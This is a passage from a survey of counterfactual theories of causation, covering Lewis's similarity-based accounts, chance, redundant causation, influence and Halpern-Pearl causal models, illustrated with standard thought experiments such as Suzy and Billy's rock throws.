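Schwarz is right about what Lewis's text covers, but this only postpones the problem, since Lewis also wanted a theory for worlds with chance. The worlds in which you win the bet are also hardly the ones we have in mind, because if their future matches ours perfectly, you are no richer and nobody remembers the bet.

A commenter on Schwarz's post suggested that Lewis could give approximate match no weight and use the resulting counterfactuals to define causation. These counterfactuals would not have to agree with what we say about bets. The proposal works better than one might expect. Suppose again that Lucky bets on heads and loses when the coin lands tails. Choosing heads surely helped to cause the loss. On the commenter's proposal, the loss does not depend on the choice, because the coin might have landed differently if Lucky had chosen tails. But a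 causal chain connects the choice to the loss. The betting slip records "heads" because of Lucky's choice, and once the coin has landed, the loss depends on what the slip records.

### Independence without causes

The fourth premise would be false if something other than causation could separate the cases. Noordhof (2005), in *Morgenbesser's coin, counterfactuals and independence*, proposes that probability can separate them, and that we should hold a later fact fixed if its chance would have been about the same whether or not the supposition was true. The coin's chance of landing tails is a half however Lucky bets, so we hold the result fixed. The man in Tichý's story is certain to wear his hat in bad weather but has only an even chance of wearing it in fine weather, so we do not hold fixed that he wears it.

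Schaffer objected to an earlier version, arguing that Lucky's chance of losing is also a half on either bet, so we would have to hold the loss fixed too. Noordhof answers that we should apply the test in stages. Once we hold fixed that the coin lands tails, a bet on tails is certain to win, so the loss no longer passes the test. He adds that Lucky could also have failed to bet on tails by not betting at all, in which case the chance of winning would have been zero.

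Noordhof also has an example against using causal independence. Fred takes his hat on 90% of rainy days and 50% of fine ones. Today it is raining and he takes his hat, but he has not noticed the weather, so the rain did not cause him to take it. Nor would fine weather definitely have caused him to leave it. Noordhof argues that Schaffer must therefore hold fixed that Fred takes his hat, and so must accept that he would have taken it if it had not been raining. This counterfactual seems false, since Fred might have noticed the sunshine and left the hat behind. By Noordhof's own test, the difference between 90% and 50% is enough to prevent his taking the hat from being held fixed.

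The test avoids causal notions because Noordhof defines independence by counterfactuals about chances, and he first evaluates these counterfactuals with Lewis's weights. But the test seems to fail in Kment's lottery. Devices B and C give ticket 17 the same chance of winning, so under the test we hold its win fixed when we consider what would have happened if the signal had gone to C.

Loewenstein uses a similar example against both kinds of independence. Susan presses the button on the coin machine, and the coin lands heads. If Lucky had pressed it instead, the coin might have landed tails. But nobody who presses the button influences whether the coin lands heads rather than tails, so on either proposal we seem to have to hold the result fixed.

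Bennett's later theory avoids this by holding the result fixed only if it would have come about through the same causal chain. It would not have if Lucky had pressed the button, so the result is not held fixed. Loewenstein finds this ad hoc, because the chain explains why the coin landed at all but not why it landed heads. The complaint has less force against Kment, who uses a similar principle to explain judgements about laws as well as coins. But both versions rely on causation or explanation, so neither frees Lewis's theory from circularity.

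### Accepting the circle

Schaffer thinks the circularity is harmless. He proposes counting only causally independent match, which answers the story of the beetle in the sealed box. This also works for Elga's egg, because what happens later depends causally on whether Gretta cracks the egg. Schaffer can therefore give the expected answers without relying on how many traces events leave.

The drawback is that we can no longer define counterfactuals first and causation afterwards. Schaffer replies that concepts generally do not have definitions, and that these two can still shed some light on each other. The facts about both may also still depend entirely on how events are arranged in the world. This view is reasonable, but it abandons Lewis's hope of explaining causation to someone who did not already understand it. Causal models rely on a similar assumption. *Gallow on causal counterfactuals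 without miracles and backtracking*, a 2023 post by Schwarz, describes an approach to the bet that starts by assuming relations of causal influence between variables.

### Counterfactuals as evidence

Kment reverses Lewis's order and explains counterfactuals in terms of causes and other explanations. Kment's *Précis of Modality and Explanatory Reasoning*, which summarizes a 2014 book, gives a later version of the principle. A fact shared with another world counts towards closeness only if everything that helps to explain it in our world is also present there. Kment thinks that this principle, together with the fact that causes usually come before their effects, explains why the future depends on the present much more than the past does. This also reverses Lewis's order, since Lewis had hoped to explain the direction of causation by the direction of counterfactual dependence.

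Even if counterfactuals do not define causes, people use them to find causes. Kment explains this practice as an extension of a method described by John Stuart Mill. Suppose we see four factors followed by an effect, and then see three of them without the fourth or the effect. If we already believe that the four include all the causes, and that causes together with the laws guarantee their effects, we can conclude that the fourth was a cause. Often we can't find or create the second situation, so we imagine it and use the laws to work out what would happen.

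To test whether throwing the rock caused the window to break, we imagine the same brittle pane and clear path without the throw. The window doesn't break, so those conditions were not enough to break it. If nothing else was relevant, the throw was a cause.

Treating counterfactuals as evidence also makes the pane that was about to burst less puzzling. That pane would have broken even without the throw, so the counterfactual test does not reveal the throw as a cause, but a test can miss a cause that is there. Lewis had to find a causal chain or change his definition, whereas Kment can look for other evidence. But Kment needs a separate account of what causation is. The principle that causes and laws guarantee their effects does not provide one, since Kment offers it only as a necessary condition, and only under determinism.

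### Causes that only raise chances

Chance also creates a problem for the definition of dependence. Suppose throwing a rock at a window gives the window a 90% chance of breaking, and without the throw it would have had a 1% chance of bursting by itself. The rock is thrown and breaks the window. We cannot say that the window would have stayed whole without the throw, because it might have burst. The break therefore does not depend on the throw by the 1973 definition.

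In 1986 Lewis replaced the definition with one based on chances. If c and e are distinct events that both occur, e depends causally on c if and only if, had c not occurred, the chance of e would have been much lower than it actually was. The throw meets this condition, since without it the chance would have been 1% instead of 90%. As before, one event is a cause of another if a chain of such dependences connects them.

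The chains still matter, because a cause can lower the chance of its effect. Suppose the trainee assassin's shot has a 50% chance of killing the victim. If he had not fired, his supervisor would have, with a 90% chance of killing the victim. The trainee makes the death less likely by firing, but if his shot kills the victim, he has still caused the death. Lewis can again use the bullet in mid-air. The trainee's shot makes its presence there much more likely, and once the supervisor has held her fire, its presence makes the death much more likely.

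Chains do not help when something raises the chance of an event without causing it. In a case of Schaffer's, the wizard Merlin casts a spell with a 50% chance of turning the king and the prince into frogs. Morgana independently casts one with a 50% chance of turning the prince and the queen into frogs. The king and the prince become frogs but the queen does not, so Merlin's spell must have worked and Morgana's must have failed. Yet without Morgana's spell, the prince's chance of becoming a frog would have been 50% instead of 75%, so her spell seems to count as a cause.

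Lewis might reply that 50% is not *much* lower than 75%. But we can change the numbers so that Merlin's spell has a 10% chance of working and Morgana's has a 90% chance. The prince's chance is then 91% with both spells and 10% without Morgana's, and Merlin's may still be the one that works. Lewis can't solve this by adding chains, because they can only add causes to his list and he needs to remove one.

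### Quasi-miracles

Lewis's new definition still relies on nearest worlds, so he also needed a ranking that works when there is chance. The main difficulty was again the case of Nixon's button. If chance is everywhere, the signal and every trace of the button press could vanish without a miracle, and a world where this happened would rank nearest under Lewis's weights.

In 1986 Lewis therefore introduced quasi-miracles, lawful coincidences in which chance outcomes "seem to conspire to produce a pattern" (quoted in Hájek). One of his examples is a monkey that types a 950-page dissertation on anti-realism. Low probability alone does not make this a quasi-miracle, because any other 950 pages of typing would be just as improbable. Lewis ruled that quasi-miracles make a world less similar to ours, so a world where every trace of Nixon's act disappears by chance is not the nearest.

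John Hawthorne objected to Lewis's theory with a story about Fred, who is about to toss a coin a million times when lightning kills him. It seems that if the lightning had missed, Fred might have got all tails. On that theory he would not have, because all tails would have been a quasi-miracle. Yet all tails has the same chance as any particular jumble of heads and tails, and Lewis allows that the jumble might have occurred. Lewis could reply that all tails would have been *possible*, and that this is one meaning of "might". Schaffer finds no linguistic evidence for this meaning, and points out that Lewis would still have to say that Fred would not have got all tails.

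Schaffer makes the problem worse by adding a bet. Suppose Fred actually tosses a million tails, and Lucky has bet against it. If Lucky had bet on a million tails, Lucky would surely have won. But Lewis's amended ranking implies that Lucky would have lost, because the nearest worlds where Lucky makes that bet lack the remarkable run.

Hájek compares the idea to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely next. If twenty heads in a row would be a quasi-miracle but nineteen would not, then a coin that landed heads nineteen times would not land heads on the twentieth toss. J. Robert G. Williams tried to make the notion more precise by replacing remarkable patterns with sequences that are not random in a mathematical sense. Hájek replies that we could then divide the universe into many small regions and infer, for each one, that nothing atypical would have happened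 there if you had blinked. It would follow that nothing atypical would have happened anywhere, which would itself be very atypical.

Schaffer's and Kment's theories do not need quasi-miracles. On their view, a world where Nixon presses the button is no closer to ours for matching our peaceful future, because the peace would not have the same causes or would depend on whether he pressed it. So if he had pressed it, there might have been a holocaust, and there might, by an extraordinary chance, have been none. This is an advantage of letting causation into the similarity ranking, but anyone who does so accepts the circularity.

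### Chances instead of similarity

Hájek would give up similarity altogether. He regards a typical counterfactual as a prediction made from an imagined starting point, and nobody thinks a prediction is true because it describes the future most like some other course of events. Similarity can even favour the least likely outcome. Suppose a radioactive atom did not decay last year. If it had, it would more likely have decayed early in the year than late. But Lewis's second weight favours decay at the last moment of the year, the least likely time, just as it favoured a late finger click.

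In place of the nearest worlds, Hájek uses conditional chances. The conditional chance of C given A, written ch(C | A), is the chance of C on the supposition that A happens. His rule is:

"If A were so, C would be so" is true if and only if chₜ(C | A) = 1

Here t is a "fork time", shortly but not too shortly before the time of A, when things could still have gone either way. The rule allows for every outcome that had a chance of happening. Under the rule, as Lewis held, adding detail to a supposition can change the conclusion, because the extra detail may require a different fork time. The rule does not mention causes. For Morgenbesser's coin, it gives the same answer as Loewenstein, because before you decided about the bet, your chance of winning if you accepted was only a half.

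The rule makes most everyday counterfactuals false. If you had let go of a cup, there would have been a tiny chance of a sudden updraught holding it up, so it is not strictly true that the cup would have fallen. Hájek accepts this and says such statements are approximately true, as France is approximately hexagonal. Hannes Leitgeb avoids the problem by requiring only a very high conditional chance.

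Demanding certainty would ruin a theory of causation that kept the 1973 definition, because there is always some chance that a window will break without a throw, so almost no break would depend on one. But Hájek also has a rule for counterfactuals about probabilities: "If A were so, C would have probability p" is true if and only if chₜ(C | A) = p. This rule gives us the probabilities required by Lewis's 1986 definition, and we don't have to rank worlds to get them.

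Hájek proposes this as a theory of counterfactuals, and using it to define causes would bring back an old problem. Before the thrower's arm starts to move, whether there will be a throw may be a matter of chance. Suppose we choose that moment as the fork time and ask about the arm's shadow on the lawn. Given no shadow, there was almost certainly no throw, so the chance of a break is very low, and the break would depend on the shadow. A later fork time, when the arm is already swinging, avoids this result, but the rule requires only that the time be "shortly, but not too shortly" before the supposed event.

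## Redundant causes

Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, and a moment later Billy's rock flies through the place where the bottle was. It seems clear that Suzy's throw caused the shattering and Billy's did not. But in the nearest world without Suzy's throw, Billy's rock shatters the bottle instead, so the shattering does not depend on her throw.

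A better similarity ordering helped with Nixon's button but would not help here, because Lewis's weights already give the right counterfactual, as they did for the pane that was about to burst. The problem is that people call Suzy's throw a cause even though the bottle would have broken without it.

Lewis used the term "redundant causation" for cases in which two events both occur, either would have led to the effect without the other, and the effect would not have occurred if neither had. In *Postscripts to "Causation"* (1986), he divided these cases into preemption, where only one of the two events causes the effect, and overdetermination, where each has an equal claim to being a cause of it.

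The bottle example is a case of late preemption, because Billy's rock is still on its way when the effect occurs. Causal chains worked for the trainee assassin because his supervisor had already held her fire by the time his bullet was in mid-air. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the same reasoning to Suzy's rock in mid-air. Its presence there depends on her throw, but the shattering does not depend on its presence, because Billy's rock is in the air too. Choosing a later moment does not help, because even if Suzy's rock vanished a centimetre from the glass, Billy's would still arrive and break the bottle. A chain would need some event before the shattering on which the shattering depends, but there is none, because only the shattering itself stops Billy's rock from breaking the bottle.

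Not everyone thinks such cases refute the simple counterfactual test. *Preemption and the Counterfactual Analysis of Causation* (1999), a dissertation from the City University of New York, calls the debate over how to repair the test premature. Lewis thought the test needed repair, and he tried three remedies. Each requires a judgement about how alike two things are, in addition to the ranking of worlds.

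### Two equal causes

Suppose instead that the two rocks hit the bottle at the same instant, each hard enough to shatter it. The shattering again depends on neither throw, but here it is less clear whether each throw is a cause or only the two together are. Lewis ruled out that one was a cause and the other was not, but otherwise he claimed no firm opinion. He left such cases as "spoils to the victor", a phrase he borrowed from the philosopher D. M. Armstrong, meaning that they may be settled by whichever theory does best on the clear cases.

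Even if neither throw is a cause of the shattering, the larger event made up of both throws is. If that event had been wholly absent, with neither throw occurring, the bottle would have survived. Both throws have to be removed, because if we removed the larger event by taking away just one, the bottle would still break.

Lewis changed his mind about some of these cases after reading a paper by the philosopher Martin Bunzl, who argued that they often include an intermediate event to which both causes contribute. In one of Lewis's examples, two imaginary neurons fire together and make a third fire vigorously, which sets off a fourth. If only one of the first two had fired, the third would have fired feebly, but that would still have set off the fourth. The final effect therefore doesn't depend on either of the first two neurons. But the vigorous firing depends on each of them, and the final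 effect depends on the vigorous firing. Chains of dependence therefore connect both neurons to the final effect, so both are causes.

This solution requires two decisions about similarity. The first is that a vigorous firing and a feeble one differ enough to be different events. The second is that if the vigorous firing had not occurred, the third neuron would not have fired at all, although a feeble firing seems more similar to what happened than no firing. Lewis replied, as he had about Nixon, that we learn which kinds of similarity count from the counterfactuals we accept.

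### Trumping

In the cases of preemption so far, something stops the backup before it can produce the effect. Schaffer argued that this is not always so, and Lewis illustrated the point in *Causation As Influence* with an example from Bas van Fraassen. A sergeant and a major shout "Advance!" at the same moment. The soldiers hear both orders and advance. They know they must obey the major if the orders conflict, so Lewis concludes that they advance because of the major's order and not the sergeant's. Either order would have been enough, so the advance depends on neither. Philosophers call this kind of preemption trumping.

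Perhaps hearing the major blocks the sergeant's order somewhere in each soldier's brain, in which case something does stop the backup. Schaffer rules this out with a story about magic. By a law of magic, what happens at midnight matches the first spell cast that day. Merlin casts a spell to turn the prince into a frog, Morgana later casts the same spell, and at midnight the prince becomes a frog. Merlin's spell seems to be the cause because it came first. Lewis adds that nothing happens between a spell and its result, so there is no intermediate event for a causal chain to pass through.

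These judgements are less secure than the one about the bottle. Bernstein notes in *David Lewis' Theories of Causation and their Influence* that philosophers disagree about whether trumping is a kind of preemption or a kind of overdetermination. If it is overdetermination, a theory need not imply that the major's order, rather than the sergeant's, was the cause.

### Fragile events

Without Suzy's throw, Billy's rock would have shattered the glass a little later, and it might have hit at another angle or speed. If these differences make that shattering a different event, then the actual shattering would not have occurred without Suzy's throw, and her throw is a cause after all. Lewis called an event more fragile the less its timing or manner could have varied without making it a different event.

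Some events seem at least moderately fragile. The Australian outlaw Ned Kelly would have died eventually even if nobody had hanged him, but he would have died a different death. The bottle's shattering would have to be much more fragile, because Billy's rock may be only an instant behind. We don't usually treat events as so fragile. Lewis once moved a seminar talk from October to December instead of cancelling it, because he wanted that very event to take place.

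Extreme fragility also turns almost everything into a cause. Lewis gives these examples:

- Boddie eats a big dinner and then some poisoned chocolates. The food slows the poison, so he dies a little later and in a slightly different way. If his death is extremely fragile, the dinner was one of its causes.
- Eight members of a firing squad shoot a man, and a ninth, gentle soldier refuses. If eight bullets instead of seven make it a different death, so do eight instead of nine. The gentle soldier then caused the death by not shooting, just as much as the others did by shooting.
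- A distant planet exerts a minute gravitational pull on Suzy's rock and so makes a tiny difference to the shattering. Billy's rock does the same, so even his throw would be a cause.

A more moderate standard does not solve the problem. Suppose Billy's rock is 5 milliseconds behind Suzy's, and a light headwind delays both by 20 milliseconds. The table covers only when the bottle shatters.

| Change in timing that makes it a different event | Is Suzy's throw a cause? | Is the headwind? | Are Billy's throw and the planet? |
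|---|---|---|---|
| Any change | yes | yes | yes |
| More than 1 millisecond | yes | yes | no |
| More than 10 milliseconds | no | yes | no |
| More than 100 milliseconds | no | no | no |

Any standard that counts Suzy's throw as a cause also counts the headwind. To count only the throw, we would have to apply a strict standard to it and a looser one to the wind. Lewis did not rule out such a double standard, but he said that a theory would have to explain when each standard applies, and that this project was "not so much unfinished as unbegun."

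Lewis held that speakers decide how much an event can differ before it becomes a different event, and that they have never settled on a precise standard. If a singer performs badly with laryngitis, we can say that the performance should have been postponed, or that it should have been cancelled and another one held later, and mean the same thing. This looseness is harmless when we talk about concerts, but it is more of a problem for a definition of causation that requires us to say whether an event would have been the same one.

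L. A. Paul suggested avoiding the question by saying that e depends causally on c if, without c, e would not have occurred at all or would have occurred later than it did. Suzy's throw meets this condition because it made the bottle shatter sooner, whether or not a later shattering would have been the same event. The headwind does not meet it, because without the wind the bottle would have shattered earlier. But Lewis and Paul both came to prefer "at a different time" to "later", which makes the headwind a cause again. Lewis then added differences of manner. The resulting theory no longer depends on when two shatterings are the same event, but it still counts the dinner and the planet as causes.

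### Quasi-dependence

In 1986 Lewis leaned towards a different solution, based on the intuition that whether a process is causal depends only on the laws of nature and on what the process is like in itself. If Suzy had thrown her rock exactly as before while Billy was at home in bed, the shattering would have depended on her throw. Since the process from her hand to the bottle is the same in both cases, it should be causal in both.

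The definition can be put in four steps:

1. Take an actual process that begins with c and ends with e.
2. Consider the processes that are just like it in themselves and occur under the same laws, whatever their surroundings and whichever world they are in.
3. If the last event depends on the first in the great majority of these, "as measured by variety of the surroundings", then e quasi-depends on c.
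4. Count c as a cause of e if a chain leads from c to e in which each step is a case of dependence or quasi-dependence.

Suzy's throw passes easily, because most surroundings contain no second rock about to hit the bottle. Billy's throw fails, because his rock never touched the bottle, and a copy of its flight through the broken glass would not shatter anything. If both rocks hit at once, both throws pass, so each is a cause under the definition.

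The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that quasi-dependence could handle early and late preemption without chains. Lewis kept the chains because of a case John Etchemendy described to him, in which the laws guarantee that the backup is present whenever the cause is. Every copy of the whole process then has a backup, so the effect never depends on the cause. A copy of just the later part of the process may have no backup, so that part can serve as a link in a chain.

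The comparison relies on two judgements that Lewis left open. The first is how closely the copies must match, since they need not be exact. Billy's rock pulls very slightly on Suzy's, so the process without him is only "near enough" the same. The second is how to measure the variety of surroundings. In the bottle example, almost any reasonable choice on either gives the same answer.

By 2000, however, Lewis had decided that quasi-dependence was "a bad idea", partly because of trumping. The sergeant shouts and the soldiers advance, just as they would if the major were silent, and in that case the advance would depend on the sergeant's order. The advance therefore quasi-depends on the sergeant's order, and the prince's transformation likewise quasi-depends on Morgana's spell. This is a problem only for those who share Lewis's judgement that the sergeant's order and Morgana's spell are not causes.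 Someone who regards trumping as overdetermination could accept the sergeant's order as a cause along with the major's.

Cases of double prevention, where a cause prevents something that would have prevented the effect, are harder to dismiss. In a story of Hall's that Lewis retells, Billy pilots a fighter escorting a bomber. He shoots down an enemy interceptor that would have shot down the bomber, and the bomber hits its target. The bombing depends on Billy's shot. But suppose the interceptor had been about to receive an order to return to base without attacking. Then the bombing would not have depended on the shot, though the shot and the bombing would have been exactly the same. Whether the shot was a cause seems to depend on the surroundings, contrary to the intuition behind quasi-dependence.

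Hall adds a second escort pilot, Hillary, who would have shot down the interceptor if Billy had failed. The bombing no longer depends on Billy's shot, though Hall thinks the shot is still a cause. Quasi-dependence was meant for this kind of case, but there may be no process to compare. The interceptor falls and the bomber flies on, but nothing has to travel from the interceptor to the bomber. The attack that matters did not happen, and it may have no definite location.

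Lewis also imagined laws under which flying objects sometimes make small random jumps. Under these laws, Billy's throw and most of his rock's flight, together with the impact of Suzy's identical rock, are just like a process in which Suzy is absent and Billy's rock jumps forward at the last moment and hits the bottle. In that second process the shattering depends on Billy's throw, so the actual shattering quasi-depends on his throw. Denying that events from two different rocks form a single process would avoid this result, but the definition would then need a non-causal rule for which events belong together.

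### Influence

Lewis's third solution, in *Causation As Influence*, uses what he calls alterations to compare small changes in the cause with changes in the effect. An alteration of an event is either a very fragile version of it or a very fragile alternative that resembles it, and we don't have to say which. The actual event, exactly as it happened, counts as one of its own alterations.

An event c influences a distinct event e if and only if both occur and:

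- there is a substantial range c₁, c₂, … of different, "not-too-distant" alterations of c, including the actual one; and
- there is a range e₁, e₂, … of alterations of e, at least some of which differ, such that if c₁ had occurred, e₁ would have occurred, if c₂ had occurred, e₂ would have occurred, and so on.

As before, c is a cause of e if a chain leads from c to e, but each step is now a case of influence. Lewis compares looking for influence to finding out how a machine works by wiggling one part and seeing what else wiggles. In an example from Goh (2020), Sylvie throws a rock at a vase while Bruno laughs beside her. If Sylvie had thrown a millisecond later or slightly harder, the vase would have shattered differently, whereas changes in Bruno's laughter would have made no difference to the shattering.

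For Suzy and Billy, we make the same changes to each throw while leaving the other alone. Billy's rock is again 5 milliseconds behind.

| Small change | If we make it to Suzy's throw | If we make it to Billy's throw |
|---|---|---|
| A heavier rock | the bottle shatters differently | no real change |
| Aimed at the neck of the bottle | the neck breaks first | no real change |
| Thrown 1 millisecond sooner | the bottle shatters 1 millisecond sooner | no real change |

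Suzy's throw therefore influences the shattering and Billy's does not, apart from the negligible gravitational pull of his rock. The same test distinguishes the major's order from the sergeant's. The soldiers would have retreated if the major had shouted "Retreat!" and the sergeant "Advance!", but they would still have advanced if the orders had been swapped.

Simon Keller raised a difficulty for this test. Suppose both officers shout "Retreat!", and the soldiers retreat because they think the sergeant is better placed to see danger. If he had given any other order, they would not have been alarmed and would have obeyed the major. The sergeant's order seems to have no influence, although it caused the retreat. Lewis replied that we may hold fixed the soldiers' thought that this is a time to obey the sergeant, and vary his order. They would not have had that thought if he had given another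 order, but Lewis had not limited the test to the alterations closest to actuality. This reply saves the theory but gives up some of the guidance that similarity was supposed to provide.

Chains are still necessary, because a backup can remove influence as well as dependence. Lewis takes an example from Harry Frankfurt. A neuroscientist reads Jones's brain and will take control if he is about to do anything except what she wants. He does what she wants, so she leaves him alone. No change in his initial brain state would have altered his behaviour, but that state influences his brain activity after she has decided not to intervene, and that activity influences his behaviour. *Frankfurt style counterexamples to influence theory of causation* (Jovanović 2025) uses similar cases against Lewis's theory.

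### How distant is too distant?

If Billy had thrown 6 milliseconds sooner, his rock would have reached the bottle first and changed how it shattered, so his throw seems to influence the shattering after all. Lewis answered that when comparing the two throws, we should set this alteration aside as "too distant". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that he then needs some measure of distance, because similar alterations of Suzy's throw are supposed to count.

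With these figures, Lewis could exclude any change of 5 milliseconds or more for both throws. But Billy's rock could be half a millisecond behind, and the limit would have to shrink with the gap. We could instead exclude any change that lets Billy's rock arrive first. That gives the right answer however small the gap is, but we would be choosing the rule because we already know whose rock broke the bottle, not because of how much one throw resembles another.

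Lewis was content to leave the limit to context, and in one case he thought this was an advantage. A fielder catches a ball that was heading for a high, thick wall with a window behind it. People hesitate to say whether the catch kept the window from breaking. According to Lewis, the answer depends on whether we are "in a mood" to count alterations in which the ball flies over the wall or smashes through it. This explains the hesitation well, but it is less useful for Suzy and Billy, because no one counts Billy's throw as the cause, whatever their mood.

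### Slight influences

Influence comes in degrees, and almost everything has some. Bernstein gives the example of a dog wagging its tail near a shattering window. Lewis replied that we can ignore negligible differences, just as we call a box empty when it contains a little dust. Even when Suzy's throw makes only a small difference, it may make a much larger one than Billy's, and people treat a large difference of degree as if it were all or nothing.

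This reply works for the planet and the dog, but not for the headwind, which delays the shattering by more than Suzy's throw hastens it. It also fails for Boddie's dinner, which noticeably affects his death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a similar example from Bennett, in which rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. Bennett thought that the rain caused the delay but not the fire. Lewis notes, however, that Bennett later gave up the general view that events that hasten an effect are causes of it and events that delay it are not.

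Lewis accepted that delaying an event can be a way of causing it. Doctors treated Ned Kelly's wounds so that he would live long enough to hang, and Lewis counted them, along with the judge and the hangman, as causes of his actual death. Kelly's case supports this view better than Boddie's, because the doctors kept Kelly alive for the hanging, whereas the dinner only slowed a poison that was going to kill Boddie anyway.

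### The button and the switchboard

Schaffer (2001), in *Causation, influence, and effluence*, argues that influence is neither necessary nor sufficient for causation. In one example, Pam is in a room with a single button, and Bob is in another with a huge switchboard. Vic is strapped to a chair and covered in electrodes. Pam presses her button, Bob just watches, and Vic is electrocuted.

Pam's press is clearly a cause, but it has little influence. It makes no difference whether she uses a finger or her nose, because the button always sends the same shock. Schaffer then removes most of the influence that remains:

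1. Bob will deliver the same shock if Pam delays by even a millisecond. Whether Vic gets a shock therefore no longer depends on whether she presses.
2. Pam's button has only just started working. If she had pressed it any sooner, nothing would have happened, and Bob would have delivered the shock at the time when Pam actually did.
3. All that remains is that her press makes the shock come a millisecond sooner. A barking dog has as much influence on a shooting if it startles the sniper into firing a millisecond early.

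Intermediate events do not help, because Schaffer can give each of them a backup that is a millisecond behind. He can remove that gap too by making the button magical. Pam presses it at noon, at six Bob sets his magic switchboard to produce the same result, and a law of magic makes the first spell of the day take effect at midnight. Pam's press now has no influence. Lewis's answer to the original Merlin story worked only because Merlin had other spells to choose from. Bernstein reports that Michael Strevens and John Collins have also described trumping cases in which changes to the cause make no difference to the effect.

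Bob's watching has much influence. If he had behaved a little differently, he could have strengthened the current or sent it through other electrodes. By Lewis's definition he seems to be a cause of the electrocution, though he only watched. One could reply that using the switchboard is too distant from watching. Schaffer answers that Lewis also considers the case in which Pam merely stood and watched, which is the same change in reverse. Schaffer could also replace the switches with motion detectors, so that Bob only has to raise a hand or stick out his tongue.

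Accepting Bob as a cause would also affect theories of perception. Suppose you hallucinate a man walking into a laboratory and, by coincidence, Bob has just walked into the laboratory where you are lying. You don't see him, because his presence did not cause your experience. But he could easily adjust the equipment attached to your head, so on Lewis's theory his presence influences what you experience. A theory of perception based on influence would wrongly imply that you see him.

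Noordhof argues in *In defence of influence?* that important parts of Schaffer's argument are defective. The case against Bob's innocence is probably the weaker half of that argument, since a man pulling switches may not count as an altered version of the same man watching. Pam's magic button is harder for Lewis to explain, because no choice of alterations gives it any influence.

Schaffer thinks Lewis left out the physical connection between cause and effect, which Schaffer calls effluence. A process connects Pam's hand, but not Bob's, to Vic's electrocution, just as one connects Suzy's hand, but not Billy's, to the broken bottle. Schaffer does not rule out explaining such connections with counterfactuals, and he suggests that c causes e when a process leading to e depends on c, so that omissions can still be causes. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl instead hold fixed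 that Billy's rock never hit the bottle and ask what would have happened without Suzy's throw.

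## Holding facts fixed

Lawyers often test for causation by asking whether a harm would have happened "but for" somebody's act. Suzy's throw fails this test. Halpern and Pearl apply the test while holding fixed that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. Without Suzy's throw, no rock would have hit the bottle and it would have survived, so her throw counts as a cause. In general, c causes e if e depends on c when we hold some suitable fact fixed.

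The simplest version of the theory lets us hold fixed only what actually happened. Suzy's rock hit the bottle, so we cannot hold fixed that it missed. If we could, Billy's throw would pass the test too.

The test requires us to say what would happen in a rather strange situation where Billy throws accurately but his rock still fails to hit. Halpern and Pearl work this out with equations instead of a ranking of worlds.

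### Variables, equations and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables together with equations that say how some of them depend on others. The philosopher McDonald, in *Causal Models and Causal Relativism*, gives the example of a hiker who drops a match on some kindling and starts a forest fire. Three variables are enough:

- X is 1 if the match is lit and 0 if it is dead.
- Y is 1 if the kindling is dry and 0 if it is wet.
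- Z is 1 if a fire starts and 0 if it does not.

The only equation is Z = min(X, Y), which means a fire starts if and only if the match is lit and the kindling is dry. X and Y are exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model. Z is endogenous, because an equation in the model gives its value. A context is a choice of values for the exogenous variables. As long as no variable depends on itself, directly or indirectly, the context determines the values of all the endogenous variables.

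These equations have a direction, unlike those of ordinary algebra. To suppose that a variable had a different value, we make an intervention, which means replacing that variable's equation with the new value and leaving the other equations alone. If we set X to 0, the equation for Z gives 0, so without the lit match there would have been no fire. If we instead set Z to 0, we replace only the equation for Z, so the match is still lit.

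Interventions play the role that small miracles play in Lewis's theory. Suppose a model has an equation that sets a barometer's reading equal to the air pressure. Intervening on the pressure changes the reading, but not vice versa. The modeler already specified the direction of dependence by writing the equation, so nobody has to decide whether a faulty barometer is a smaller departure from the actual world than a change in the weather.

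### Suzy and Billy in five variables

Halpern and Pearl's definition of a cause exists in three versions. The "modified" one is the simplest, according to Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*. Given a model and a context, X = x is a cause of an outcome if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. X = x and the outcome both actually hold.
2. There are some other variables (possibly none) such that, if we hold them at their actual values and set X to some different value, the outcome no longer holds.
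3. X = x contains nothing superfluous. X may stand for several variables at once, and in that case no smaller group of them meets the second condition.

The model of the rock-throwing has five endogenous variables. ST is 1 if Suzy throws, and BT is 1 if Billy throws. The context settles both. The other three have these equations:

- SH (Suzy's rock hits the bottle) is 1 if and only if ST = 1.
- BH (Billy's rock hits the intact bottle) is 1 if and only if BT = 1 and SH = 0.
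- BS (the bottle shatters) is 1 if and only if SH = 1 or BH = 1.

The table works out the values in the context where both children throw.

| What we do to the model | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set ST to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set ST to 0 and hold BH at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set BT to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If we only remove Suzy's throw, Billy's rock hits and the bottle shatters anyway. If we also hold BH at its actual value of 0, the bottle doesn't shatter, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, whichever actual values we hold fixed. SH does not depend on BT, so it stays at 1 when we remove his throw, and the bottle still shatters. To prevent that, we would have to set SH to 0, which is not its actual value.

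The third condition stops the two throws together from counting as a cause, because Suzy's is enough by itself. If both rocks instead hit at the same instant, the bottle shatters if ST = 1 or BT = 1. Only removing both throws saves the bottle, so the pair is a cause and neither throw is one on its own. Andreas and Günther (2022), in *Actual Causation*, consider this a mistake, though they note that Halpern calls each throw "part of a cause". Halpern and Pearl's 2005 version did count each throw as a cause, because it also let us hold variables at values they did not actually have.

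This shorter model would not distinguish Suzy from Billy in the original story, because it leaves out the variables for the two hits, which record whose rock arrived first. The verdict therefore depends on whether the model includes those variables.

Halpern and Pass admit that holding facts fixed seems "somewhat ad hoc" at first. They defend it as a way of following one path of influence at a time. Suppose a person's gender affects a lender's decision both through salary and through the lender's beliefs about who is reliable. To find the effect through salary alone, we change the gender while holding the lender's opinion of this person's reliability at its actual value. Similarly, holding BH at 0 isolates the path from Suzy's throw through her own rock.

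### The definition without equations

Halpern and Pass then show that the definition needs only counterfactuals, not causal models, and that these counterfactuals can come from a similarity ordering. One reason to want this is that the original definition covers only causes that consist of variables having certain values. It doesn't cover a cause of the form "A or B", or claims about what Alice would do if she believed that a vaccine worked.

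In the general version, we first choose a set of statements that we are allowed to hold fixed. Relative to that set, A is a cause of B if and only if:

1. A and B are both true.
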